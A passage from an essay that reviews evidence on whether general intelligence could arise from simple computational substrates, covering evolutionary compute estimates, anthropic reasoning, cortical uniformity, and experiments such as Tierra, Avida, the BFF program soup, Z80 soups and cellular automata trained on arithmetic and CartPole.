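Testing the candidates is harder to skip, because a brain has to develop, learn and act in a world before anyone can tell whether it is any good. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that her figure leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment. Shulman and Bostrom think that abstract settings such as games or theorem-proving might be enough, and a faithful copy of nature does seem unlikely to be the best training ground. If intelligence does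 need a rich physical world, though, the simulation would take far more computation. Robots in the real world would avoid the simulation, but they would have to live at normal speed, so important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

The computation needed also depends on where the search starts. Cotra's estimate and Shulman and Bostrom's both begin with animals that already have neurons. That starting point suits a design like Gregor and Besse's, with a small neural network at every point of the grid, but a plain cellular automaton has to produce something like a neuron first. Life on Earth took most of its history to do that, and about 5 × 10^30 bacteria and similar cells are alive today. If that many cells had each performed just one operation per second for three billion years, the total would be 5 × 10^47 operations, millions of times Cotra's figure. This is only an illustration,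 and most of what those cells did may be irrelevant to intelligence. But Eric Baum, whom Shulman and Bostrom cite, argues that the organisation of the genome was a valuable early development, because it represents organisms in a form that suits evolutionary search. If so, a designer who skips the early stages has to supply a substitute for that organisation.

Baum's rough count of all the creatures that have ever lived, between 10^30 and 10^40, is also too small for evolution to have been a blind search. Even if every creature had carried a different genome, 10^40 trials would cover only the possible strings of about 133 bits, and even a very small bacterial genome holds about a million bits. Evolution got so far because small changes to an organism often make a small difference to its survival, and selection can act on those differences. In an artificial medium where almost every change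 is ruinous, even 10^41 operations might achieve very little.

### Why our own existence says little about the odds

Whether intelligence evolves on nearly every planet with life or on only one in 10^1000, everyone able to consider the question lives on a planet where it evolved. Shulman and Bostrom point out that, because of this observation selection effect, we cannot infer from our own existence that evolution can be expected to produce intelligence. If the odds were close to one in 10^1000, a faithful rerun of evolution on a computer would almost certainly fail, and the estimates above would be far too low because they cover simulating only one planet.

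How much this weakens the evolutionary argument depends on the unsettled philosophical question of what people may conclude from the fact that they exist. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, they should reason as if they were picked at random from all observers of some kind. Every observer finds that intelligence evolved on their planet, so this finding favours neither hypothesis. The *self-indication assumption* adds that existing is itself evidence for hypotheses with more observers. If intelligence evolves easily, there are 10^1000 times as many planets like ours, a factor that outweighs practically any contrary evidence.

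This is a strong conclusion to draw from reasoning alone. The self-indication assumption also implies that we should be certain the world contains infinitely many observers like us, if we initially give that any chance of being true. Shulman and Bostrom accept that some people will find such conclusions objectionable, so they also look for evidence that the selection effect can't explain.

Other animals provide some evidence that the route can work. Observers are bound to find intelligence among their own ancestors, but they need not find it in other branches of the tree of life. Suppose a trait that our ancestors never needed occurs on either 1% or 100% of planets with observers, and we initially consider both equally likely. Finding the trait on Earth makes the 100% figure 100 times as likely as the 1% figure.

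The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved large brains, memory and tool use. Our ancestors split from those of crows about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Evolving an animal that solves problems with tools from one with a worm's nervous system therefore can't be astronomically hard, at least on a planet like this one.

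The repeated cases leave two gaps in the evidence. Crows, octopuses and people all inherited neurons, and Shulman and Bostrom say that neurons evolved only once, so their origin might have been a freak event. Some biologists now think that comb jellies evolved neurons separately, which would make a freak event less likely. The common ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made later intelligence possible. This happened with eyes, which evolved in many lineages but all use light-sensitive proteins that the animals' common ancestor already had.

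The other gap is between the intelligence of crows and that of people, and only the human lineage has crossed it. The first species to reach a human level may take over the niche and prevent a second from doing so. But octopus or crow intelligence may also work in a way that evolution can't extend to human reasoning.

### What the timing of evolution adds

The physicist Brandon Carter concluded from our late arrival that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable. On Earth, it took most of the planet's habitable period. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should have expected to appear earlier, and it would be a coincidence if the typical time happened to match the lifetime of a star.

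The same reasoning limits how many lucky accidents there can have been. A step is *hard* if it would typically take longer than the whole habitable period. The chance of completing n hard steps in a time t is proportional to t^n, so if there are many hard steps, the planets that succeed mostly do so near the end of that period. If Earth stays habitable for another 1.1 billion years, humans appeared about 80% of the way through its habitable period. About 21% of successful planets (0.8^7) would finish that early if there were seven hard steps, but only about 0.1% would if there were 30.

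The record is still compatible with a few hard steps, but their timing can't show how hard each one was. Robin Hanson compares them to locks that someone has to pick within an hour. For people who succeed, a lock that would normally take a million years takes about as long as one that would normally take ten hours. The model does suggest that at most one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

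Together with the evidence from crows and octopuses, this makes it much less plausible that evolving intelligence took extreme luck after the first nervous systems appeared than before. The existence argument is therefore weakest for a plain cellular automaton, the purest version of the substrate proposal, because it would also have to get through the earlier stages, which a grid of small neural networks could skip.

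### Is the cortex one general mechanism?

The neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain that handles much of perception, language and planning, looks similar almost everywhere, with about six layers of cells and similar connections between them. In 1978 Vernon Mountcastle, who had discovered that cells in the cortex form vertical columns with shared functions, proposed that every part of it performs the same basic operation. On this view, an area is visual or auditory only because of what connects to it. If he was right, evolution produced much of human intelligence by adding more of one general-purpose material, which makes the neocortex a close natural example of a substrate.

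Mriganka Sur and colleagues tested a version of this idea in newborn ferrets, whose brains are very immature. They damaged the usual targets of the nerve fibres from the eyes and cut off the input from the ears to the auditory thalamus, a relay station for sound. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, which still sent its signals to the auditory cortex. When the ferrets grew up, cells in their auditory cortex responded to light. Many responded most strongly to lines at a particular angle, as cells in normal visual cortex do, and the auditory cortex contained a map of visual space.

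In 2000 Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur reported that ferrets could use this pathway to see. They rewired only one side of each brain, then trained the animals to go to one spout for a reward after a light and to another after a sound. During training, the lights appeared where the normal side of the brain could see them. When the researchers then showed lights that only the rewired side could see, the ferrets went to the spout for light.

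The ferrets' auditory cortex processed vision slightly less well than a normal visual cortex does. Its map of line angles was less orderly, and the ferrets were less able to make out fine stripes. The experiments also swapped only one sense for another. Sight and hearing both supply streams of patterns from the outside world, and tissue that can process either may still be unable to support planning or speech. Evidence from people goes a little further. When people who have been blind from an early age read Braille, their visual cortex becomes active, and disrupting it with magnetic pulses causes reading errors.

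Other experiments show that much of the brain's layout develops without input. Matthijs Verhage and colleagues bred mice that lacked a protein neurons need to release chemical signals. The mice died at birth, but their brains had formed normal layers, pathways and synapses. Tomomi Fukuchi-Shimogori and Elizabeth Grove added a second source of a growth signal, FGF8, towards the back of the cortex in mouse embryos. Some developed a partial second copy of the area that receives signals from the whiskers. Growth signals such as FGF8 therefore help determine where areas form, and the ferret experiments show that input then strongly influences what an area can do.

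Areas of the neocortex also differ more than Mountcastle's proposal suggests. The layer that receives most sensory signals is thick in the visual cortex and barely visible in the motor cortex. Outside the neocortex, the cerebellum contains about four-fifths of the human brain's neurons and has a completely different circuit. The hippocampus and basal ganglia, both important for learning, have different circuits again. The brain as a whole looks more like a modular system with one large general-purpose part.

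The genome is more encouraging for supporters of substrates. It has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits, while a human brain has at least 10^14 connections. The genome can't list every connection, so it has to encode rules for growing them. Substrate researchers hope to find a similarly short program that produces something very large. But the genome's rules act through living cells with thousands of kinds of protein, a much richer medium than a row of coloured squares.

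Even if the cortex were perfectly uniform, that would not be evidence for tiny local rules over large networks, because the unit that repeats is an elaborate circuit with many types of neuron. The closest analogue to such a cortex in current AI is arguably the transformer, which stacks many copies of one block and can learn to handle text, images or sound depending on its training data.

### Copying the functions instead of the machinery

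In *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation*, Page (2026) argues that AI researchers should borrow the functions that brains evolved to perform, but not their neural design. He began by asking what even an amoeba can do, and arrived at six basic functions. An organism has to regulate how much energy it mobilises (Arouse), pick out the inputs that matter (Orient), judge whether something is good or bad for it (Valence), locate itself and other things (Position), distinguish itself from its surroundings (Boundary), and adjust to experience (Attune).

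A function is included in the list if organisms can't survive without it, it appears in lineages that evolved it independently, evolution has preserved the machinery behind it, and it doesn't reduce to other functions on the list. Escaping from danger doesn't meet the last criterion, because an animal has to judge the threat, locate it, pick a way out and mobilise energy, and any of these can go wrong while the others still work.

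Under this theory, a substrate doesn't need to resemble a brain, and its designers would have six specific functions to look for. Page also suggests that missing functions may explain why current AI systems make up facts, follow instructions hidden in a text, or lose old skills when they learn new ones. He presents these ideas as a working hypothesis. Showing that the functions evolved independently will be difficult because amoebae, insects and mammals share an ancestor that may already have had all six.

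The theory gives substrates no particular advantage, since engineers could build the same functions into a modular system or train a large network to perform them. It also sets a low bar for general intelligence, because an amoeba already has every function on the list. The list therefore can't explain what separates an amoeba from a person.

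## Experiments where replication and problem-solving arise from random programs

Researchers can run evolution hundreds of times on a computer, record every mutation and count how many runs succeed, whereas life on Earth offers only one history to study. The early experiments started with a hand-written program that copied itself, but some of the latest start with random bytes.

### Tierra and Avida

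Tierra is a simulated computer in which programs compete for memory and processor time. Ray (1991), an ecologist, started it with a hand-written program that could already copy itself but do nothing else. According to *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, the program was 80 instructions long and the memory held about 60,000 instructions. Once copies fill most of the memory, the system starts deleting programs, mainly those that are old or make many errors. Random bit flips cause mutations. Almost any mutation breaks a program in ordinary machine code, so Ray designed a language in which programs survive mutation more often. It has only 32 instructions, and a jump goes to the nearest matching pattern instead of an exact address.

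A single flipped bit could make a program treat a point in the middle of its code as the end, so that it copied only its first 45 instructions. The offspring lacked the copying code, but it could reproduce by running a neighbour's, which made it a parasite. Programs with some resistance to parasites then became common. Parasites that could overcome this resistance appeared later, as did programs that captured a parasite's processor time and used it to copy themselves. At the end of another run, which lasted 15 billion instructions, Ray examined a program that did three rounds of copying in each pass through its loop. This reduced the time spent on the loop's bookkeeping, a technique programmers call loop unrolling.

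Ray described this as open-ended evolution, the continued production of new and more complex forms, but the long runs make that hard to accept. When size itself brought no advantage, programs stayed at around 80 instructions for a long time, jumped abruptly to between 400 and 800, and never moved beyond that range. In one run that favoured large programs, lengths reached more than 23,000 instructions, though longer programs are not necessarily more capable. Gregor and Besse write that evolution in Tierra "eventually peters out", and Scientific American's *Life Evolves. Can Attempts to Create ‘Artificial Life’ Evolve, Too?* also reports that complexity and novelty level off in Tierra and similar systems.

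In 1993 Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown created Avida, which adds problems for programs to solve. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains that programs in Avida earn extra processor time by completing computational tasks, so they copy themselves faster. Ten years later Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study how complex features evolve, in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*. They started 50 populations with a program that could copy itself but could not do any logic, and rewarded nine logic functions, with larger rewards for harder ones. The hardest, called EQU, compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they agree, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. The language has only one logic instruction, and a program must use it at least five times to compute EQU.

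EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. In the population that Lenski and colleagues examined most closely, it appeared after 111 genetic changes and depended on 35 of the program's 60 instructions. Of those 35, 22 also served simpler functions. The second-to-last change knocked out a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half, yet EQU stopped working when the researchers reversed that change. Evolution can therefore sometimes get past a step that is harmful at the time.

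The simpler functions mattered as a group, but no single one was essential. When Lenski and colleagues stopped rewarding one or two of them, EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations (34%, compared with 46% when all were rewarded). They conclude that complex functions evolved by building on simpler ones, provided that selection also favoured the simpler ones. This is encouraging for evolutionary search, but it also explains where Avida stalled, because by the end of the closely studied run the most common program could perform all nine functions and no further rewards were available.

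### A grid of small neural networks

Gregor and Besse ran their grid of up to 160,000 neural networks without a list of tasks. Each network could carry information from one moment to the next. The grid also contained energy and usually four to nine chemicals. A network could pull these from neighbouring points, push them away, and make enzymes that turned one chemical into the next in a cycle. All but one of these reactions released energy. A network that ran too low on energy died, and one with plenty could copy itself, with small random changes, into an empty neighbouring point.

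Different kinds of network often coexisted. In one run, two kinds shared a region for a long time while a third occupied a nearby area where the networks' activity had left fewer chemicals. In a smaller version with evolution switched off, two populations rose and fell in a pattern like predator-prey cycles. These results somewhat support the claim that evolution without a fixed target can sustain variety.

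No intelligence appeared. The networks could not adjust their connections during their lives, so any improvement had to come from mutation. Gregor and Besse wanted every network to carry a learning rule that could itself evolve, but they had no suitable rule. They name this as the most important missing piece. The gap is large, because a learning rule that works in any situation is much of what researchers hope such a system would produce.

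### How the program soup works

The next experiment removed both the hand-written ancestor and the ready-made networks. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), a team mostly at Google, used this procedure:

1. Fill a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes.
2. Pick two programs at random and join them into one string of 128 bytes.
3. Run the string as a program for up to 8,192 steps. It can overwrite any part of itself, including instructions it has not reached yet.
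4. Cut the string in half and return both halves to the soup.
5. Repeat with other pairs, and occasionally change a byte at random.

Nothing in the procedure scores a program or copies it. The main language, BFF, has ten instructions, so most of the 256 possible bytes do nothing when the computer reaches them. Two markers, a read head and a write head, move along the string. One program that arose in the soup copies itself by looping through three instructions:

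```
{   move the write head one place left
.   copy the byte under the read head to the write head
>   move the read head one place right
```

Both heads start at the first byte. The write head's first step to the left wraps it around to the end of the joined string, so the program copies itself backwards over its partner. The copy still works because the program reads the same in both directions. After the computer cuts the string in half, the soup contains two such programs, and each can overwrite another partner.

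Replicators took over the soup in about 40% of runs within 16,000 epochs (rounds of pairing). Replicators that happened to be in the soup from the start can't explain many of these takeovers. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran 1,000 random soups for only 128 epochs, replicators took over in three. A hand-written replicator placed in the soup took over 22% of the time in the same number of epochs, so if random soups often started with replicators, more of these short runs should have ended in a takeover. Mutation wasn't necessary, since about half of the long runs with no mutation and a fixed order of pairings still ended in a takeover. The team concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and each other.

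Similar results appeared in variants of another simple language, Forth, and in the machine code of two real processors, the Z80 and the 8080. In one version of Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs.

SUBLEQ was the exception, because no replicator arose from random programs in billions of executions. This language is universal and has a single instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result is zero or less. When the researchers put a handwritten replicator in the soup, its copies often took over. Cotler and colleagues proved that a universal medium may be unable to support replication at all. Even in a medium that can support it, as SUBLEQ does, replicators may be too rare to appear.

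The likely reason is length. The shortest replicator Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write in SUBLEQ took 60 bytes, and even a modified version of the language needed 25. The difficulty of finding a replicator by chance grows exponentially with its length, as in Levin's search. A particular string of 25 bytes turns up about once in 10^60 random tries, although the odds improve if many different strings can replicate. The team expects length to be critical but not the only factor.

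### Whether the soup is a good way to search

Random search can also find replicators, as John Koza noticed in earlier work on Lisp programs. The 2024 experiments could not show whether interaction between programs in the soup produces replicators faster than random search does, because they detected replicators by how much the soup could be compressed, which changes only after a replicator has spread.

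Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), whose team includes two of the original researchers, built a test in *BFF* for whether an individual program is a replicator. It runs a program next to random bytes for five generations, repeats this several times, and checks how many bytes keep reappearing in the same places. The test let them count how many programs each method had to try before it produced a replicator.

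| Source of the programs | Programs tested before the first replicator | Compared with the soup |
|---|---|---|
| Soup | 5 million | – |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million | 5.8 times as many |
| Random bytes, at the frequencies the soup writes them | 1.7 million | about a third |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 | about one-eleventh |
| The same, with the value 64 among the instructions | 94,000 | about one fifty-third |

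Knierim and colleagues put the last advantage at about 25, apparently because they divided the number of interactions, each of which involves two programs. They added the value 64 because heads 64 places apart point to the same position in each program, which makes copying easier, so the best sampler contains some human knowledge about the language. Even so, a simple rule for choosing random bytes did far better than the soup.

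The soup changes only a small share of bytes at a time, so comparing it with sampling whole programs afresh may seem unfair. Knierim and colleagues therefore also tried mutating existing programs at similar rates, between 0.5% and 2% of bytes per round. When all bytes were equally likely, this took 200 million to 950 million programs, 40 to 190 times as many as the soup needed. When the mutations followed the byte frequencies that the soup writes, the number fell by a factor of 20 to 27, to between 10 million and 35 million. Most of the soup's advantage over plain mutation therefore seems to come from making useful bytes more common, which an experimenter can do in a line of code. The best-tuned mutations needed fewer than two million programs at every rate.

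There was also little sign that the soup assembles replicators from progressively larger parts. Knierim and colleagues blocked interactions that joined pieces of code beyond a set level of complexity. Replicators still appeared, with only a modest delay under fairly strict limits, but they could no longer take over the soup. Replicators need interaction to spread, since programs that mutate separately cannot copy themselves over one another. But BFF gives no reason to think that interaction is an unusually good way to find new programs.

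### Making the soup solve problems

The original soup did not reward programs for doing anything besides surviving. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), also mostly at Google, added problems while still leaving replication to arise by chance. They filled a grid with 524,288 random 32-byte Z80 programs and divided it into 32 niches, each with a particular polynomial for programs to compute. Eighteen of the polynomials were linear, such as 2n, ten were quadratic, such as n² + n, and four were cubic. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so a program has to multiply by adding repeatedly in a loop.

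Before two programs interact, the system tests the first on three random inputs between 0 and 15. In the n² + n niche, for example, an input of 5 should give 30. A program that fails has a 30% chance of interacting, while one that passes has a chance of up to 100%, reduced if it runs for a long time. The system then joins and runs the two programs as in the earlier soup. Passing the test never copies a program, so one that answers correctly but can't replicate eventually disappears when another overwrites it. Avida gives programs more help, because its language has a built-in copying instruction and solving a task directly speeds up reproduction.

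Programs that could both copy themselves and solve their task appeared reliably over a million epochs. Cicala and colleagues counted a niche as solved when at least a tenth of its programs gave the right answer for all 16 inputs. Tests during evolution drew from the same 16 inputs, so the experiment does not measure whether the programs can extrapolate to unfamiliar ones.

#### The shift to compact replicators

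The first successful replicators were long chains of paired instructions, each pair loading two bytes and pushing them into the partner's memory. They needed all 32 bytes for copying, so the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. Later, replicators based on LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, took over. These can be as short as four bytes, which left up to 28 bytes free for arithmetic, and the number of solved tasks began to rise.

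Compact replicators also survive mutation better, since most of their bytes can change without affecting the copying. They therefore took over even without tasks, but more slowly. Cicala and colleagues then disabled LDIR and its close relatives, leaving only LDD, which copies one byte at a time and needs a loop around it. With tasks, replicators built on LDD consistently replaced the long chains. Without tasks, the replacement was still incomplete after ten million epochs. The need to solve problems had changed how the programs reproduced, even though the test did not reward any aspect of reproduction.

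#### The effect of a running cost

The penalty for running time didn't change how often programs solved their tasks, but it made them faster. As Cicala and colleagues raised the penalty, more programs stopped as soon as they had the answer.

In a minority of runs, programs also came to behave differently in the test and in interactions. The system put the test input in one of the processor's small storage slots, called registers, and set the same register to zero before an interaction. Fifteen of the 16 possible inputs are not zero, so the register's value usually distinguishes the two phases. Some programs stopped early only when the register was not zero. Others skipped their copying code during the test, where copying wasted 32 to 46 steps because the system discarded the copy.

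Two of the evolved programs ran a copy instruction in one phase but not the other, using the same bytes in both. When the register was not zero, the processor read the two bytes of the copy instruction as part of a memory address, so no copying happened. When it was zero, a jump started the processor one byte further along, and it read the same two bytes as an instruction to copy. The programs still had to compute the right answer in the test, so they gained only time. Nobody had meant the register to reveal which phase was running, but mutation and selection were enough to produce code that exploited the difference.

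### Why isolated populations failed

The harder tasks depended on occasional contact between niches. In the standard set-up, a program's partner is a neighbour 95% of the time and a random program from anywhere in the grid the other 5%. With no mixing, programs solved only linear tasks. With 50% mixing, they did worse on the harder tasks than with 5%, perhaps because unrelated programs kept overwriting those suited to a niche.

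To test whether isolated niches were too small, Cicala and colleagues ran each task separately with all 524,288 programs, 32 times as many as a niche contains. These populations solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all among the simplest. Partial credit for nearly right answers made no significant difference. That is a problem for any plan to reach a difficult goal by scoring candidates on how close they come, since a program whose answer is numerically close may need completely different code to solve the task.

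With 5% mixing, a program that had solved an easier task could land in a harder niche and give evolution a better starting point there. Cicala and colleagues traced which solved niche each successful lineage had last passed through, and a common path was:

```
2n  →  n² + n  →  2n² + n  →  n³ + n² + n  →  n³ + n² + n + 3
```

They then gave the whole population one task at a time. It did markedly better on quadratic and cubic tasks when the tasks followed this path than when they followed a more obvious order beginning with n, n² and n³. The tracing shows only where a lineage had been, and the code for a solution may have come from elsewhere. Still, the comparison suggests that people may be poor judges of which easy problems lead to a hard one. A mixed population can find a route by itself if someone has put suitable problems in the neighbouring niches.

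### What evolved replication costs

In a control experiment, Cicala and colleagues had the system do the copying. Whenever two programs interacted, it replaced the second with an exact copy of the first. The niches, tests and mixing stayed the same.

| Tasks | Share of runs that solved them, evolved copying | Share of runs that solved them, built-in copying |
|---|---|---|
| 18 linear | large majority | large majority |
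| 10 quadratic | roughly 50–60% | over 96% on average |
| 4 cubic | 3.8–7.0% | 21.0–30.8% |

Built-in copying is error-free and leaves all 32 bytes for the task. Evolved copying, however, produced more varied routes to each solution, even when the researchers raised the mutation rate in the control. They acknowledge that this variety did not help programs solve more tasks. It might help on problems where the usual route is blocked, but the experiment contains no example of that.

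Evolved replication is the main point of the experiment for people who want to know how life could begin, but the control is the better design for building a machine that solves problems. The control is also closer to the emergent models of Bocchese and colleagues, in which an outside program does the copying.

### Growth towards general ability

The soup experiments show that replication and simple computation can arise together from random bytes, without anyone writing either. This was in doubt because both abilities had to fit in the same 32 bytes, and evolution could easily have produced replicators that did nothing else. The result is much weaker evidence that general ability would arise the same way.

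The most advanced program came from an extension with 64 niches and harder polynomials. It computed n⁶ + n² + n in 32 bytes by rearranging the sum as n(1 + n(1 + n⁴)), which avoids storing each power of n separately. Changing one byte turned it into a program for a polynomial of degree 14. The code is ingenious for something nobody designed, but it still does the same kind of arithmetic and keeps only the last eight bits of each answer. Cicala and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were simple and closely related, and that 32 bytes limit how complex a solution can get. Longer programs would allow more complex solutions, but would also make the search space much larger.

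*JaxLife* (Lu, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) uses a richer world instead of a list of problems. Its agents are controlled by neural networks. They gather energy from the land, send messages and reproduce through a built-in action that copies the network with small changes. They can also change the land and program simple robots. The researchers showed that the world can support universal computation by arranging robots by hand to carry out Rule 110, but the evolved agents did nothing comparable. In a run with 128 agents, the agents and their robots created diagonal strips of fertile land and travelled along them, which Lu and colleagues call rudimentary agriculture and tool use. Energy use surged, then fell when the structure collapsed.

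They also tested whether more agents would lead to more complex behaviour. No meaningful patterns formed with 32 agents, while larger populations produced large-scale structures. But with 256 agents, the population went through booms and sharp declines as it exhausted its food, and messages had almost no influence on agents' behaviour. Results also varied widely with the starting conditions. The relationship between computing power and ability was much less regular here than the one that supports scaling.

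Access to other tasks may help these systems more than extra computing power. An isolated population did not evolve programs for the harder polynomials even when it had 32 times as many programs, but a population connected to niches with other tasks did. In Avida, the complex function also evolved through simpler functions that earned rewards. People chose the tasks in both experiments and did not test the evolved programs on a different kind of problem. Tierra had no set tasks, so its programs adapted only to each other. Parasites and defences against them evolved, but after billions of instructions the programs were still programs for copying themselves.

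## Experiments that train a substrate to do tasks

In the program soup, evolved copying interfered with problem-solving. Most researchers who want a substrate to perform a task don't use evolved copying.

### Arithmetic in a row of coloured cells

EM43 is Bocchese and colleagues' name for the four-colour row that turns 10 into 20. For each function, they used a search to set 60 entries of the colour table and the colours of the program cells. Most functions used ten program cells, so the search had to make 70 choices with four options each. Training used inputs from 0 to 30. Each candidate was scored on how far its answers were from the correct ones, with penalties for failing to halt or ending without a readable answer. The score ignored the intermediate steps. The researchers then tested the results on inputs up to 1,000, with no limit on running time or row length.

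| Function | Runs | Generations | Candidates scored per run | Correct in training | Correct on larger inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + 1 | 8 | 20 | 0.8 million | 100% | 100% |
| 2x | 8 | 90 | 3.6 million | 100% | 100% |
| x mod 4 (the remainder after dividing by 4) | 8 | 150 | 6 million | 100% | 100% |
| x/3, rounded | 8 | 400 | 16 million | 100% | 100% |
| double x if it is odd, otherwise leave it | 2 | 500 | 20 million | 100% | 100% |
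| a × b | 2 | 800 | 32 million | under 20% | under 10% |

The first five results are impressive for something so small. An ordinary feed-forward network that learned x mod 4 for x up to 30 would not continue the repeating pattern, because its output levels off or follows a straight line far from its training data.

Multiplication failed even on the training inputs, and Bocchese and colleagues could not isolate the cause. They suspect too little compute, the limits on time and length during training, the interface, or the automaton itself. The interface does make multiplication awkward. It represents each number as a red cell at that distance from the origin, so 7 × 7 and a single 7 produce the same starting state. The answer to 30 × 30 has to appear 900 cells from the origin, and changes spread by at most one cell per step, so the row needs at least 870 steps to produce it.

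### How much searching it took

EM43's 70 choices are 2 bits each, so it has 140 bits and about 1.4 × 10^42 possible settings. The search for x mod 4 scored 40,000 candidates in each of 150 generations, or 6 million in all, and all eight runs succeeded. If only one setting worked, a blind search of 6 million candidates would have had about 4 chances in 10^36 of finding it.

The scores may have guided the search very well, or a great many settings may compute x mod 4. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because Bocchese and colleagues report no random search for EM43. If one setting in a million works, random guessing would also have found one. This is a serious possibility, since Knierim and colleagues found that well-chosen random bytes beat the program soup.

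For multiplication, the program had 50 cells, which brings the total to 220 bits, or about 1.7 × 10^66 settings. That is 10^24 times as many as for x mod 4, but the search scored only about five times as many candidates. Six functions are too few to estimate how fast the required effort grows with task difficulty, which matters more for general intelligence than any of the five successes.

### How the row computes a remainder

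A diagram of the row over time, with each step drawn below the previous one, shows that the row computes x mod 4 by repeated subtraction. The red input marker moves four cells to the left every four steps. When the run halts, the marker's distance from the origin is the remainder. An input of 15 passes through 11 and 7 and ends at 3. An input of 30 ends at 2 after seven shifts, and 70 also ends at 2, after seventeen.

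This explains the extrapolation, because the colour table is the same everywhere and a cycle that carries the marker from 30 to 26 can also carry it from 930 to 926. Bocchese and colleagues use the term *geometric grokking* for regular patterns like this that stay the same at every input size. "Grokking" is an established term for a neural network's sudden change from memorising its training data to generalising. The visible mechanism is better evidence than the test scores because someone could check the repeating cycle and prove that it works for every input. But the interface represents numbers as distances, which makes subtracting 4 a simple movement, and the researchers accept that the patterns may be partly a product of the tasks and interface they chose.

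Wolfram's *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024) reported almost the opposite. To find a three-colour automaton whose pattern would die out after exactly 40 steps, he randomly changed one of the 27 entries in its rule table at a time and discarded changes that took the lifetime further from 40. He also trained "rule arrays", in which each cell can follow a different rule at each step. After 50,000 mutations, one of these came close to computing a simple function with a few jumps. The method usually worked, but he could not identify a mechanism in most of the solutions. He could construct a simple solution to one survival task by hand, but random mutation normally missed it. Wolfram concluded that machine learning picks out complicated behaviour that happens to give the right results.

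The difference probably comes from what each task required. A lifetime of 40 is one number for one starting state, so a rule can reach it by accident. Rule arrays have enough free choices to handle each training input separately. EM43 had to get about 30 answers right with one short table, which is hard to do without a method.

### The Game of Life with only the program free

EM43 gets a new colour table for every function, but in another experiment Bocchese and colleagues kept the rule of the Game of Life and let the search change only the starting pattern. This is closer to the setting of the latent universality theorem. The program consisted of two or three gliders, and the search could vary only their positions. The encoder represented the input x by a 2×2 block of live cells, which is stable when left alone, at a distance of 2x cells along a diagonal. The gliders then hit the block.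 Once the board stopped changing, the decoder found the leftmost isolated 2×2 block and converted its horizontal position into a number.

With two gliders, the search found programs for x − 2, x − 1, x + 1, x + 2 and x + 5. Training used inputs up to about 10, and the programs were right on every test input up to 200. The search failed to find a program that adds 1 to even numbers and subtracts 1 from odd ones. After a million attempts with three gliders, the best program was right on 50% of the test inputs, the same score that a program that always adds 1 would get.

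The layout of the board largely explains both results. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, returning to its original shape each time. When the input rises by 1, the block is two cells further along the diagonal, and the gliders reach it eight steps later in the same arrangement. The same collision then happens two cells further on, so the answer also rises by 1. A set of gliders that adds 5 to one number will therefore add 5 to nearly all of them. It also cannot treat odd and even numbers differently, unless the gliders start so close together that they disturb one another or debris comes back from the edge of the board. The perfect extrapolation is therefore less impressive than EM43's, and the failure on odd and even numbers may be due more to the interface than to the Game of Life.

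Random placement of gliders did almost as well as evolutionary search. Bocchese and colleagues conclude that similar programs have unrelated scores, so the search has nothing to guide it. This is plausible because moving one glider by a single cell changes how it meets the block. Depending on the alignment, the collision may push the block, destroy it, or throw off debris that hits whatever comes next. Each collision affects the next, so after a few, two nearly identical programs can end in completely different states.

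The two-glider tasks are weak evidence for this conclusion because the search space was small. Two gliders with the same shape and direction fit into the 18-by-18 program region in about 33,000 ways, and the random search made 40,000 attempts. Any method would have found a solution if a few existed. Three gliders fit into the odd-even task's larger region in about 32 million ways, so a million attempts covered about 3% of the arrangements.

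### Balancing a pole

In CartPole, a standard exercise, a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it, and earns a point for every time step before the pole falls or the cart leaves the track. Pushing at random earns about 20 points.

The Game of Life controller sorted each of four measurements (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turning) into one of six bins and put a block of live cells in that bin. The board then ran for up to 300 steps, and the number of live cells in certain regions determined the direction and strength of the push. The best controller averaged 417 points out of 500 in training and 317 in 20 new episodes. Some drop is normal when a search keeps the highest of many noisy scores. When Bocchese and colleagues stopped resetting the board between pushes, performance fell nearly to the random level because live cells left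 over from earlier decisions accumulated.

A continuous medium did better. It was a row of 19 cells, each holding a real number that changed smoothly under the influence of its neighbours. Evolution chose only three weights for the rule, one each for the left neighbour, the cell itself and the right neighbour, and offspring inherited their parent's final state. The best controller averaged 735 points out of 800 over 1,000 new episodes. It balanced the pole well but usually let the cart drift off the track eventually. The controller may have made so little use of the cart's position because that input entered to the left of the output cell, and signals in this medium travelled less reliably to the right than to the left.

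The experiment shows that signals can cross a simple medium and produce a sensible action, but CartPole is an easy problem. Bocchese and colleagues point out that linear controllers can solve it. A linear controller just multiplies each of the four measurements by a fixed number and adds up the results.

### Telling food from poison

The other control task included a conventional neural network for comparison. Agents with three distance sensors moved around a flat world and collected items. The items were food in some phases and poison in others but always looked the same, and a phase lasted 300 steps on average. An agent had to taste an item, remember the result, and then chase or avoid the rest until the phase changed.

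The substrate was an 8-by-8 grid in which each cell held a fast-changing value and a slow-changing one. Its rule and interface had 35 evolved numbers, and offspring also inherited the 128 values of their parent's state. The comparison model was a small recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. It had 117 evolved numbers, a state of 12 values, and connections between all its units. It updated once per decision, while the substrate updated several times.

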